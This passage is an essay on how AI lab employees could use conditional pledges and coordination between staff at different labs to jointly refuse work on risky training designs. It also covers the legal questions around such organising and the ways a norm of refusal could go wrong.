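Many researchers might refuse if they knew that enough others would. In 2025 an Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be substantially better than how companies were developing AI. The employee stayed because they thought it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. They would probably have quit if large fractions of staff at other labs had felt similarly, but they doubted that any meaningful group elsewhere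 was reasoning the same way.

A conditional pledge could test whether enough researchers would refuse together. Suppose eight people would each refuse to work on the new design if at least seven others did. Nobody wants to go first, so all eight keep working. If each signs a pledge that takes effect only when it has eight signatures, all eight can refuse on the same day. If only six sign, the pledge doesn't bind them and their managers don't find out that they signed.

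Someone trustworthy has to hold the list, preferably a lawyer outside the company. The pledge should name a specific act, such as declining any run on a design that fails the readability test, because people may later disagree about what a general promise to "resist unsafe training" required. It should also expire, so that an engineer doesn't learn three years after signing that the eighth signature has just arrived.

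A pledge should require enough people to matter, but not more than are likely to join. In the 2025 discussion, one participant would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees had publicly asked for everyone, including themselves, to shut down. Another thought 12 respected people inside one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. A pledge about one design probably needs even fewer people, because only a few may know how to train it.

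Some people will sign the pledge expecting it never to take effect, and may back out if it does. Still, they would be promising more than the people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, who included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, according to Fortune. Executives can sign such a letter and consistently go on training frontier models, which a pledge to decline the next run would hardly allow.

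### Alexander's proposal for two labs

In November 2026 Alexander proposed something close to a conditional pledge between groups of staff. His example is also a design that makes reasoning harder to monitor. If OpenAI's leaders ordered such a design because Anthropic would otherwise build it first, a staff group at OpenAI could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike over the same design. If it would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would need to fear the other racing ahead.

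Alexander thinks staff may be able to do this when antitrust law deters their employers, because regulators look less closely at deals between unions than at deals between companies. He doesn't expect staff to form official majority unions, but he thinks two or more employees acting together would have enough legal protection to begin.

Alexander admits that his own example may be on the border of legality. Its legality would be more doubtful if the two chief executives had quietly arranged it, or if the demand had no plausible connection to working conditions. Staff can't meet that last condition by arguing that the end of the world would also be bad for working conditions, because the law considers whether an event harms the workplace more than it harms everything else. An engineer with a mortgage may be unwilling to take the legal risk, but Alexander would accept it. He expects small penalties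 and useful publicity, and thinks a court case might last longer than the time left before AGI.

Alexander thinks staff have leverage mostly because good researchers are scarce and expensive, and companies don't want to lose dozens at once. He therefore wants staff to act soon, before AI can do their jobs. He concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design, but hopes that a deal between two staff groups would give the industry or a government something to copy.

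Staff already have some help with organising. The Irish Times reports that the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as a side project to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it the week Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She told people who were staying to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Alexander says the group is supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. Neither account mentions staff at two labs jointly refusing a run, so nobody knows whether his plan would work.

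### What could go wrong

A norm of refusal might leave the most dangerous runs to the least careful people. Suppose five members of the invented team each have a 30% chance of noticing a real danger, and the other 15 each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least three of the 20 object is about 60%. If the first five stop working on the run and their judgements no longer count, it falls to 18%. The lab should therefore keep showing objectors the test results and counting their judgements after they move to other work, though this won't help if they leave the company.

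Labs might also use the norm to make a run appear to have more support than it did. A company could announce that anyone was free to refuse and that nobody did, without mentioning that it had shown the results to only three people and given them little time to review them. To judge such a claim, outsiders would need to know how many people saw the evidence, how many objected and how the company responded. Evaluators could publish this information without revealing anything about the model.

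Some managers will suspect that staff want the norm in order to advance other causes, and some will be right. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, several groups reject the use of their labour for mass surveillance or war. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) names both AI and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, as new reasons for tech workers to unionise. These may be good causes, but a researcher who supports military work might not join a group that opposes it, even if she shares its fears about training.

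This is another reason to treat declining to work on a run separately from stopping it. A lab can let people decline work for any serious moral reason, including a political one, because it loses only their labour. It can allow them to stop a run only on evidence about that run. An engineer who opposed a military contract could refuse to work on it but couldn't halt training because of it.

The hardest limit to overcome is that staff groups in San Francisco and London can't bind a lab in Hangzhou. But a lab that refuses one design gives up much less than one that refuses to train at all. The lab in the invented case could still do a large run on its current design, so it would lose only the advantage of the new one. Unless that advantage is large, the lab could wait without falling far behind a foreign rival that went ahead. If it is large, the refusal will be much harder to sustain, and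 staff would probably need governments to reach an agreement that also covered the rival.
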